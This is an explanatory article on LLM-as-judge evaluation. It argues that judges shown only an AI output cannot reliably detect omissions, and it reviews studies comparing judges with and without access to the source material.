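# Reference-free judging: why AI judges miss omissions and what they must see to catch them

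## What can a judge be shown, and what counts as an omission?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads another AI system's output and reports whether it is acceptable and what is wrong with it. The output can be a summary, a translation, an answer, a piece of code or a series of actions. People can judge these too, but slowly. *Artificial Authority*, an article on LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians and an LLM judge scored summaries of health records on nine attributes. The physicians took about ten minutes per summary and the judge took 22 seconds.

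An AI judge can use only what its designers show it, which is often little more than the output. From the output alone, it can tell whether a text is fluent, consistent and plausible. Omissions are harder to detect because the missing content isn't in the text. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much judges miss for this reason and what judges would need to see to catch more omissions.

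### How a judge works

In their survey of the field, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, write judging as a function:

$$(\mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}) = E(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{R})$$

A judge's inputs are the type of evaluation $\mathcal{T}$ (score one item, compare two, rank a list), the criteria $\mathcal{C}$, the item $\mathcal{X}$ and, optionally, references $\mathcal{R}$. It returns a result $\mathcal{Y}$, an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ and feedback $\mathcal{F}$ for improving the item. The source, meaning the material the output had to respect, such as an article, a transcript or an instruction, is not a separate input, so designers have to decide whether to include it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) points out that general-purpose judges usually get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with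 a scoring guide or a reference answer (an output already accepted as good for the same task), while checks built for summarisation also get the source document.

In practice the function is a prompt. The one in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the judge a question and an answer, tells it that it has no reference material, and lists five signs of hallucination, meaning fabricated content: suspiciously specific details, contradiction of well-known facts, false confidence, internal inconsistency, and plausible invention. The judge returns a probability, a confidence score and its reasoning. The prompt in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also gives the judge an article. The judge checks whether the article supports every part of the answer and returns one of two verdicts. Under both prompts, the judge checks only the statements the answer makes, so an answer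 could pass even if it left out half of the important information.

Some judges return a list of defects. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, each defect consists of a stretch of the output and a reason for objecting to it. This format suits wrong statements better than missing ones. The format also affects the consequences of a judge's mistake. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish scores per criterion, choices between two texts, and pass-or-fail checks in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. A wrong score or choice can lead a hospital to pick the wrong model, while a wrong pass lets a harmful text through.

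Besides evaluation, developers use judges to filter data and to supply rewards in training. *DKL* (2026) had a judge rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and discarded every pair rated below 10, which removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge picks the better of two outputs and another model learns from those choices, so a blind spot in the judge affects what that model learns.

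### One consultation, several kinds of access

In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post of February 2026, Ehud Reiter gives the example of a patient who tells the doctor that he feels hot all the time. If the summary of the consultation leaves this out, the result could be a misdiagnosis. AI scribes produce such summaries by turning speech into a transcript and then summarising it, as NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains. The guidance lists missing critical information as a clinical hazard and says users should review the output. Suppose the patient came about a cough, and the scribe's note reads "three weeks of cough, chest clear, return if no better", with no mention that he feels hot.

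A judge that sees only the note can check for contradictions, odd doses or bad grammar. It will find none, because the note coherently describes a man with a cough and a clear chest.

The judge can also be shown the question, which for a scribe means the request it was working from, perhaps with a template of headings. These indicate what sort of thing belongs in the note, so the judge could flag an empty heading for allergies. It might even flag a note about a cough for not mentioning temperature, but it can't determine whether the patient brought it up.

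A reference note, such as the doctor's own note on the same consultation, reveals the omission if the doctor recorded the heat. If the doctor forgot it too, the two notes agree and the judge can't detect the omission by comparing them. The comparison can also lead the judge to flag a false omission, when the doctor recorded a detail that the AI note was right to skip.

The transcript is the source, and with it the judge has everything it needs to find this omission. A judge that sees the output together with its source is a *grounded* judge. One that sees the output, and perhaps the question, without the source is *ungrounded*. (Kumar and colleagues call them informed and blind.)

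When a judge is shown an opponent's criticism, the opponent looks for omissions instead of the judge. In a debate, two models argue opposing answers before a judge, in this case that the note is adequate and that it isn't. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and nobody contradicts it. An opponent that has read the transcript can point out the missing symptom, but a judge that hasn't read it must then decide whether the criticism is true or made up. Researchers have run both procedures with judges that could read the underlying text and with judges that couldn't, so you can't tell from the word "debate" alone what the judge saw.

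The last kind of access, a log of the system's actions, matters for agents, which act as well as write. Some scribes fill in health records, draft referral letters or suggest next steps. With a log, a judge could check whether the scribe filed the referral that the note mentions, and which records it opened first. Judges seldom see such logs. According to Kumar and colleagues, standard judge templates have no place for the policy a system was meant to follow or the tools it called, and agent benchmarks mostly score the final outcome.

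A judge can have several of these kinds of access at once, such as the transcript, the reference note and a critic, but more access is not always better.

### Two meanings of "reference-free"

The term "reference-free" names only what the judge lacks. In machine translation, a reference-free judge compares the translation with the original sentence, which is always available. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) contrasts this with a *source-free* judge, which gets the translation and a human reference translation but not the original. Only the reference-free judge has the evidence that decides whether the meaning came across. In the paper's example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," the proposal could be either man's. A human translator may have to pick one, and a judge with only that reference for comparison may then mark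 down a translation that picks the other man or keeps the ambiguity, though the original permits both.

Summarisation research uses "reference-free" in the same way. *DocAsRef* (2022) defines reference-free metrics as functions of the summary and the input document. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a detector that works from input and output, so both kinds of checker have the source.

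Elsewhere, "reference-free" often means that the judge has neither a reference answer nor a source. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reference-free judge sees an instruction and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The instruction is a partial source because it states what the user asked for, but it often contains few of the facts that a good answer needs. *From Text to Voice* (2026) studies agents that call software tools, and its reference-free judge doesn't see the correct call. All three agents scored higher with that judge than with one that did see it. The researchers suspect that judges that see the correct call penalize minor deviations, but the same gap would appear if judges that don't see it were missing real errors.

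Li and colleagues' survey defines a reference-free judge as one that relies on intrinsic standards of quality *or* on agreement with the source, which covers both meanings. Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether the judge could have noticed that the man felt hot. They can tell from "grounded" and "ungrounded", though Gain and colleagues reserve "source-grounded" for judges whose verdicts actually depend on the source, because some translation metrics that receive both source and reference rely mostly on the reference. As used above, "grounded" means only that the judge has the source, and it may still use it poorly.

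### What counts as an omission

The note also left out the doctor's greeting and the patient's remarks about the parking, which nobody would call an error. A good summary leaves out most of its source, so a judge can't count everything missing from the output as an omission. Reiter argues that one has to work out which content the text needs to serve its purpose, and check for that. The rest doesn't have to appear, and including it may make the text less useful. (Translation is a special case, since one can usually assume that all the content should carry over.) An omission, then, is content that an output needs for its purpose but lacks. Leaving the heat out of the medical note is an omission, but leaving it out of a letter confirming the man's next appointment is not.

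This is hard to apply because someone has to decide what the purpose requires, so researchers often use a proxy. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as clinically important information that safe care requires and that appears in the reference text but not in the output. This definition takes the purpose into account but excludes anything the writer of the reference forgot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the facts established in the transcript appear in the note. They acknowledge that this is stricter than good clinical practice, since a concise note can legitimately leave some of those facts out.

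They therefore grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Losing a critical fact could change the patient's care, while losing a peripheral one probably does no harm. Two leading models that graded the same details without guidance barely agreed beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. An omission can also be partial, because deleting one mention of a fact may leave another in the note. About a third of the 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in sound notes appeared in more than one place.

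The opposite of an omission is a commission, an error in what the output says, whether added or altered. If the note claimed that the man had no fever, that would be a commission. The two can be hard to tell apart. Fox and colleagues describe notes in which a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" becomes a definite diagnosis. The note leaves out the doctor's doubt, but the result is a wrong statement that a judge can point to, so it counts as a commission.

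Hallucinations get more attention than omissions. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". But Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### How to measure a judge

In this example with invented counts, 100 notes each lack one important fact, and each is paired with an acceptable version that differs only in including that fact. Four judges score all 200 notes and flag those they consider unacceptable.

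| Judge | Flawed notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | Flawed twin scored lower / tied / higher | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 80 / 20 / 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.90 |

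The detection rate is the share of flawed notes the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound notes it flags. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of sound notes passed, which for judge C is (0.40 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.675. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores below its twin, with ties counting half, so C gets 0.50 + 0.40 / 2 = 0.70. Chance is 0.5 for both balanced accuracy and paired discrimination.

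Judge A has a perfect detection rate and is worthless, because it flags everything. B is nearly as bad, though "finds 90% of omissions" would look splendid in a brochure. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show what this does to a comparison between systems. If a share $x$ of a scribe's notes are flawed, a judge with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ will flag a share

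$$y = d\,x + f\,(1 - x)$$

so that a true difference $\Delta x$ between two scribes shows up as $(d - f)\,\Delta x$. Say one scribe leaves out something important in 10% of its notes and another in 30%. Judge B flags 85.5% of the first scribe's notes and 86.5% of the second's, and the 20-point difference has shrunk to a single point. C preserves 7 points of it. The factor $d - f$, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always rank judges in the same order.

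Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when flaws are rare. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items, 8.3% of which are violations. One judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the other items, while a second catches 57% and passes 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85) even though it misses more violations. Balanced accuracy, which averages each judge's two rates, is higher for the first judge (0.81 versus 0.75).

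A single number still doesn't show how many of a judge's flags are false, which a clinic would want to know. If 100 notes in 1,000 are flawed, judge C raises 85 flags, and 45 of them are false. For this reason, Fox and colleagues always report the detection and false-alarm rates together. They call detection usable only if it beats the false-alarm rate by more than chance and false alarms stay at or below 10%. The single number is convenient for choosing between judges, but the two rates seem the safer guide when deciding whether to deploy one.

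Judge D is unusual because it almost always ranks the flawed note below its twin but flags almost nothing. A lower flagging threshold might help, but if scores vary more between consultations than between twins, no threshold will separate flawed notes from sound ones. In real use there is no twin to compare with, which is why Fox and colleagues treat paired discrimination as a ceiling on what a judge could do.

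The trade-off between the two rates also appears with real judges. When Pakull and colleagues had models look for errors in German letters to cancer patients, the configuration that caught the most clinical errors (90%) agreed least with the experts overall. A reasoning version of the same model caught only 62%, but a larger share of its flags were correct.

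## Why can an output with something missing look complete?

The scribe's note about the cough looks complete because a different consultation could have produced the same note. It would have been a good summary if the patient had reported only a cough, but he also said that he feels hot all the time, and the note leaves that out.

### The same words from two situations

Kumar and colleagues use the word *world* for everything an output had to respect. Suppose two worlds, $w$ and $w'$, lead a system to write the same output $y$, which is acceptable in $w$ but not in $w'$. An ungrounded judge computes its verdict $J(y)$ from the output alone, so it returns the same verdict in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. A grounded judge computes its verdict $J(y, w)$ from both the output and the world, so its verdict can differ between the two worlds.

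A judge could try to hedge by flagging the output only some of the time, say with probability $p$. But it can't make $p$ depend on the world. It therefore catches the flawed case with probability $p$ and raises a false alarm in the sound case with the same probability, which gives a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{p + (1 - p)}{2} = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is. A stricter prompt raises $p$ and a more lenient one lowers it, and neither helps the judge tell the two cases apart.

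Over many different outputs an ungrounded judge can still beat chance, because some texts turn up more often when something has gone wrong. The general limit is a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. In words, processing a message can't add information about what lay behind it. In symbols, let $A$ be whether the output is acceptable, $Y$ the output and $V$ the verdict. If the judge learns about $A$ only by reading $Y$, then

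$$I(A; V) \le I(A; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A more capable judge may extract more of what the text reveals about its own acceptability, up to $I(A; Y)$ and no further. Kumar and colleagues rely on this inequality but don't estimate either side of it, so the argument establishes that there is a ceiling without showing how low it is. That takes experiments.

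The same reasoning gives a minimum for what a judge has to see, and it is less than everything. Suppose the judge gets a digest $h(w)$ of the world instead of the world itself. Kumar and colleagues, adapting a theorem from cybernetics, call the digest adequate when

$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y, w) = a(y, w') \text{ for every } y$$

Two worlds can have the same digest only if every possible output deserves the same verdict in both. A digest of the consultation can leave out the remarks about parking, since they change no verdict, but it must include that the man feels hot.

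Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by human annotators. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't allow it to determine the cost. But one of them gave a range of \$100 to \$300 per square foot, possibly rising to \$400 or \$500. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the answer alone three times, and it found no error each time. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer and cited the price range.

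Strictly speaking, this answer contains an error of commission, because it makes a false statement about the passages. But the statement is false only because the passages contain a price that the answer should have included. If they had contained no prices, the reply would have been correct. It even looks like good behaviour, since a careful assistant should decline to guess when it lacks the information.

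### How often does a silent note hide something?

The argument shows that the judge will be wrong somewhere, and an example with invented numbers illustrates how often. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients tell the doctor about an allergy, and the scribe omits 10% of these allergies from its notes. The other 80% have no allergy, and their notes don't mention allergies.

Out of 1,000 patients, then, 200 report an allergy. The scribe records 180 of these and misses 20. The notes without any mention of an allergy number 800 + 20 = 820, and the probability that such a note hides one is

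$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.02}{0.82} \approx 2.4\%$$

The probability that the note omitted an allergy was 2% before anyone read it. Reading it and finding no allergy changed that probability by less than half a percentage point.

Let's assume the 820 notes don't differ in any other relevant way. A judge that passes all of them is right 97.6% of the time but finds no missing allergies. If it flags all of them, it finds all 20 but raises 800 false alarms, so someone has to check 41 notes for each allergy recovered. A clinic might decide that checking every note is worthwhile, but then it doesn't need a judge. A judge given the clinic's exact statistics could report a 2.4% chance of a missing allergy for every note, which is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which notes to open.

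The transcript settles the matter for each of the 820 patients, since an allergy either came up in the conversation or it didn't.

### Why a missing item is harder to find than a wrong one

The judges discussed so far can't look anything up, but in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a difficulty that remains even for a reviewer who can. They study answer keys, which are meant to list every answer that should count as correct. Let $V$ be the set of all candidate answers, $S^*$ the acceptable ones, and $\hat{S}$ the list under review. A wrong inclusion is an item in $\hat{S}$ but not in $S^*$, and an omission is an item in $S^*$ but not in $\hat{S}$.

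The reviewer can ask a perfect oracle whether any candidate belongs to $S^*$, but has to name the candidate first. Observation 2 of the paper is that a single query therefore exposes a wrong inclusion, because the item is already on the list, while finding an omission requires the reviewer to come up with the missing item.

Suppose a note lists penicillin and latex as a patient's allergies, and a reviewer can ask the patient yes-or-no questions about any of 100 substances. Two questions are enough to check the two listed allergies, but any omission must be among the other 98 substances. A reviewer who asks about 97 of these and hears "no" every time still can't rule out an allergy to the last one, because the patient would have given the same answers either way. This is essentially the proof, and it is the same argument as the one about two worlds, with the unasked question in place of the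 unseen transcript.

The result holds only if the reviewer has fewer queries than there are candidates outside the list and has no certificate of completeness, such as the number of items the list should contain or the categories it should cover. If the patient mentions having three allergies and the note lists two, the reviewer knows that one is missing, though not which. Such certificates tend to be unavailable in the cases that matter, because someone who knew what a complete list looked like could have written it.

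Observation 2 is about the worst case, and it applies to people as much as to language models. A reviewer under these conditions can't certify that nothing is missing, but can still notice omissions, as Chen and colleagues stress. For example, a doctor who starts by asking about the most common allergies might find the missing one on the third question. A transcript changes the situation because it contains a limited number of statements, so a reviewer with enough time can go through all of them.

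### The planted-error test

Chen and colleagues tested whether models notice omissions by planting errors in answer keys. They took 240 sets of three to eight synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and used each set as the answer key to a question asking which words can have a given meaning. Every key appeared in three versions: the exact set, the set plus two plausible wrong words, and the set minus two correct ones. The reviewing model had to name words to remove and words to add. A planted word counted as caught if the model named it for removal, and a deleted word counted as recovered if the model named it as an addition.

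The reviewers were three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters.

| Reviewer | Wrong inclusions caught | Omissions recovered | Ratio | Needless removals per exact key | Needless additions per exact key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 7.1 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 5.8 | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 2.3 | 1.09 | 5.46 |

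The two smaller models caught wrong inclusions about six to seven times as often as they recovered omissions. They added the wrong words rather than simply being reluctant to add any, since they added about one per key even when the key was already complete.

The largest model looks much better on omissions until one gets to the last column. It proposed more than five needless words for a key that needed none, which would roughly double most of the keys. With that many guesses it was bound to hit some of the missing words. (A few of these additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the false alarms are probably somewhat overstated.)

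Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and added a second task without this fuzziness. In this task, the model reviewed 114 keys, each of which was supposed to list every word in a set of 15 that satisfied a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model saw the 15 words and the rule, so it had all the information it needed to find a missing word.

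The gap in raw detection had shrunk a lot. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of wrong inclusions and recovered 64% of omissions on the rule task, compared with 86% and 57% on the synonym task. But it also proposed changes to keys that were already correct. It suggested removals for about 65% of these keys on both tasks, and additions for 54% on the rule task and 84% on the synonym task.

Subtracting these false-alarm rates from the detection rates leaves the model clearly above zero for wrong inclusions, at +0.30 on the rule task and +0.20 on the synonyms, but not for omissions. There it scores +0.09 on the rule task, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to +0.20, so its apparent success on that task could come entirely from a tendency to add words. On the synonyms it scores −0.27.

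The negative score suggests that subtracting false alarms is a harsh correction, because any addition to an exact key seems to count as a false alarm, while a detection requires the particular word that the researchers deleted. But the scores for wrong inclusions are affected by the same mismatch, and they stayed positive. The test also gives no credit to a reviewer that only says a key looks short, so it measures whether models can repair omissions more than whether they can notice them. Within those limits, the rule task is the stronger evidence, because nobody can dispute which words contain a double letter.

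Part of the problem may be that models are bad at writing complete lists, which matters when choosing a method if a source is available.

### What the text can still give away

The two-worlds argument assumes that the judge's only information about the case comes from the output, and that the output is the same in both worlds. This premise often fails in practice. An ungrounded judge can do better if it has some background information about the subject or if the output is more revealing.

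A judge with background knowledge can catch some omissions. Some of the 820 notes might list an adrenaline auto-injector, a device for treating severe allergic reactions, among the patient's medicines. If 30% of the patients with a missing allergy carry one, and so do 0.5% of the patients without an allergy, that makes 6 notes of the first kind and 4 of the second. The judge can flag these ten notes and be right about six of them, far better than the 2.4% it would get by flagging every note. But 14 missing allergies remain among the other 810 notes, where the probability of a hidden allergy is now 1.7%. The judge has found the omissions that left a trace elsewhere in the text and has made little progress on the rest.

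A judge also can't use general knowledge to determine what the source contained. It may be able to estimate what a second floor costs without being able to determine whether the three retrieved passages contained a price. If they didn't, the assistant was right to decline.

Kumar and colleagues found that a judge's own beliefs seem to have made it less accurate in one case. They used HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones, and expected an ungrounded judge to do better if it also saw the question. Instead, its balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher without the question. With the question, it flagged 54% of the correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone and 15% when it had the supporting knowledge. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own view of the right answer, which it then used as a reference. The two prompts also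 differed in wording, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The same could presumably happen with omissions if a judge treats its own expectations as a list of what the note should contain.

A template with expected fields helps by changing the output. Suppose the clinic's notes now have an allergy heading. For the 800 patients without an allergy, the scribe writes "none reported" under it in 760 notes and leaves it blank in the other 40. If it also leaves the heading blank for all 20 missed allergies, then 20 of the 60 blank headings are omissions. Without the template, a note that listed no allergy had a 2.4% chance of missing one. With it, a note with a blank heading has a 33% chance, and the judge can tell this without seeing the source. The template is a partial certificate of completeness, of the kind that Observation 2 excludes.

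The improvement disappears if the scribe writes "none reported" whenever it fails to pick up an allergy. Assuming it no longer leaves blanks, 820 notes then contain those words, and 20 of them are false. The original problem remains, except that the errors are now false statements instead of omissions. Templates also cover only what their designers thought of, so a form with headings for allergies, medicines and smoking has nowhere to record that a man feels hot all the time.

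Internal contradictions are a weak clue to omissions, because deleting a fact from a consistent note cannot make the remaining statements contradict each other. It can leave a visible gap, as when a note reads "avoid penicillin, see above" with nothing above it, or mentions three problems but describes only two. A careful judge can catch such gaps, but a fluent writer that never registered the fact has no reason to leave any.

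Kumar and colleagues tried this kind of check on 400 RAGTruth answers with marked errors, giving an ungrounded judge a detector for contradictions among the output's own statements. False positives fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors found also fell, from 65% to 30%. The answers were consistent with themselves even though the marked errors contradicted the passages. A judge could at least point to most of these errors in the text, which it can't do with an omission.

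### When silence is evidence

Another solution comes from economics. A buyer who asks a salesman about a car's mileage and gets no answer will suspect the worst. If readers can also treat silence as bad news, a writer can no longer hide something by leaving it out.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and the buyers know that he knows. The seller may label the box with a minimum, such as "at least six", or leave it unlabelled, but he can't lie. Grossman argues that a box labelled "at least six" must contain exactly six, because with seven apples the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, an unlabelled box must be empty.

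Suppose any number of apples is equally likely and buyers at first pay for 50 apples when a box has no label. Every seller with more than 50 apples then has a reason to label his box. The boxes left unlabelled contain 25 apples on average, so buyers lower their price, and sellers with more than 25 start labelling too. The price of an unlabelled box keeps falling until only the sellers of empty boxes have nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this unravelling. It leads even a seller with no competitors and no legal duty to disclose anything to disclose everything.

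Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls a persuasion game. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, then in equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything. (Both papers deal with a single seller, and rival speakers, who can reveal what the other left out, are a matter for debate.)

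The cough note doesn't meet the condition that the buyer can detect withholding. A buyer of apples can see that the label is missing, but nothing in the note indicates how many symptoms there were, so its reader can't see that one is missing.

Unravelling can fail even when the silence is obvious, because the speaker may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without harming the business. If investors aren't sure that the manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the point, showing that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

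The apples show how much difference this makes. Suppose that a share $u$ of sellers don't know what is in their boxes and can't label them. Buyers pay $t$ for an unlabelled box, so a seller who does know stays silent if he has fewer than $t$ apples. In equilibrium $t$ has to equal the average content of the unlabelled boxes, which come from ignorant sellers (50 apples on average) and from knowing sellers with something to hide ($t/2$ on average):

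$$t = \frac{50\,u + (1-u)\,\frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{u + (1-u)\,\frac{t}{100}}$$

Treating the number of apples as continuous, this has the solution

$$t = \frac{100\sqrt{u}}{1 + \sqrt{u}}$$

If a quarter of sellers are ignorant, $t$ is about 33, and the seller of an unlabelled box is equally likely to be ignorant or to be hiding a poor box. If only 1% of sellers are ignorant, $t$ is still about 9, so sellers with fewer than nine apples keep quiet. $t$ falls to zero, and silence becomes fully informative, only when $u$ is zero.

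An AI scribe is closer to the ignorant seller. It gains nothing by leaving out an allergy, and when its note doesn't mention one, that's usually because the patient didn't have one. A judge applying extreme scepticism would flag all 820 notes. A clinic could make silence more informative by requiring every note to address allergies explicitly, as with the template. But a scribe can also write something false, which Grossman and Milgrom rule out. The economic argument fits better when a system gains from a favourable verdict and the judge knows which facts the system had.

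Even then the judge has to be sceptical enough, and people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were too trusting of senders who disclosed nothing.

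Jin and colleagues limit that last finding to receivers who hadn't had repeated feedback. People who keep learning what was withheld from them may come to distrust silence. A doctor reading AI-written notes gets this feedback only if somebody discovers the omission.

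## How much better do judges get when they see the source?

The most direct evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who gave the same judge the same output twice, once with the source and once without. The prompts differed only in whether they included the source, so any difference between the verdicts must come from the source or from chance. They ran each judgement three times and pooled the results to reduce the effect of chance. Even without the source, the prompt listed the kinds of defect to look for.

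The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model. Some experiments also used two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

### A source or a better judge?

In the simplest test, Kumar and colleagues took 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its 11 datasets. People had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above chance. With it, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. Attaching the document raised the score by about 0.2, far more than the difference of at most 0.022 between judges that didn't see it.

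The document helped in all 11 datasets. It cut the false-alarm rate on supported claims from 43% to 15%. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 without the document to 0.795 with it. Together, these figures imply that the detection rate rose from about 58% to 74%.

In a harder test, the judges had to quote the errors in longer answers from RAGTruth. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, combine the share of flagged text that annotators had marked as wrong with the share of marked text that the judge flagged.

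| Judge | F1 without source | F1 with source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus without the source did worse than Gemini with it. But using the better model did help once it could check against the source, which improved Opus's judging almost twice as much as Gemini's.

None of these scores is good. In answers without errors, the ungrounded judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text, and the grounded ones flagged 25% to 57%. Pooling the three runs raised these rates, because a complaint counted if it came up in any of them.

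Kumar and colleagues also tested a checker built on a small, non-generative model that only tests whether one statement follows from another. The checker links each claim in the output to sentences in the source. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini with the source, and raised fewer false alarms (5.6 per error-free answer against 7.5). But on summaries that paraphrase their source, it flagged 92% of the correct ones. When the wording stays close to the source, access to the source seems to matter more than how sophisticated the checker is.

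### Counting the errors a judge has found

Kumar and colleagues tested how many more errors a judge finds with the source, using 400 RAGTruth answers containing 562 marked errors. The result depends on how one counts.

The judge writes its complaints in its own words, so they have to be matched to the marked errors. Kumar and colleagues matched them in two ways. In their "generous" method, a small language model decides whether a complaint identifies a marked error. Their "strict" method checks whether the text quoted in the complaint overlaps with the marked passage. By the generous count, the judge found 366 errors (65%) without the source and 514 (91%) with it. By the strict count, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it, which is no gain.

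The strict method is very lenient towards a judge that objects to everything. Suppose one sentence in a ten-sentence answer gives a wrong dose. A judge that quotes and objects to all ten will overlap with the error and get credit, even if its objection to that sentence is about tone. The ungrounded judge quoted heavily and got credit this way.

The generous method is closer to what a user needs, but it relies on a model to decide whether a complaint matches an error. Kumar and colleagues tested it by pairing complaints with errors from unrelated answers, and the model accepted only 3 of 300 pairs. A model from another company repeated the matching, and its totals were within two points of the originals. No person checked any of the decisions, though. The gain from 65% to 91% is plausible, but the results on labelled claims are more reliable because they need no matching.

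On FRANK, a collection of news summaries with a label for each sentence, the source helped in another way, by reducing false alarms. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the wrong sentences (84%) but only 31% of the correct ones, and balanced accuracy rose to 0.769. An earlier run scored with the strict method gave similar balanced accuracies (0.59 and 0.79), so this result doesn't depend on the matching.

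That is still a large practical improvement. If one summariser gets 20 percentage points more of its sentences wrong than another, the ungrounded judge would measure a gap of less than 3 points and the grounded judge a gap of almost 11. This benefit helps little with omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence for the judge to mark as correct.

### How far to trust these results

Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and share their prompts and logs only on request. They finished the main RAGTruth comparison and a first run on FRANK before recording any predictions. Before the other experiments, they recorded 37 predictions with 83 testable parts, but they stored them in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates. Only 32 of the 83 parts met the thresholds they had set, and two were never run. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed, but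 the basic contrast between judges with and without the source mostly held up. To their credit, they report all of this.

The range of judges is also narrow. Three models with similar ungrounded scores don't establish a ceiling, and stronger models are now available.

Other groups have found similar gains. In *MedHallu* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues tested judges on 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer. Nine general-purpose models averaged an F1 of 0.533 without the relevant research text and 0.784 with it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they left out of that average, rose from 0.737 to 0.877.

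*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test built from the same material, with 646 pairs of answers that mostly differ by a single word or number. GPT-4o's macro F1 (the average of the F1 for sound answers and the F1 for flawed ones, here out of 100) was 60.2 without a supporting passage and 91.3 with the right one. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, went from 57.4 to 71.1.

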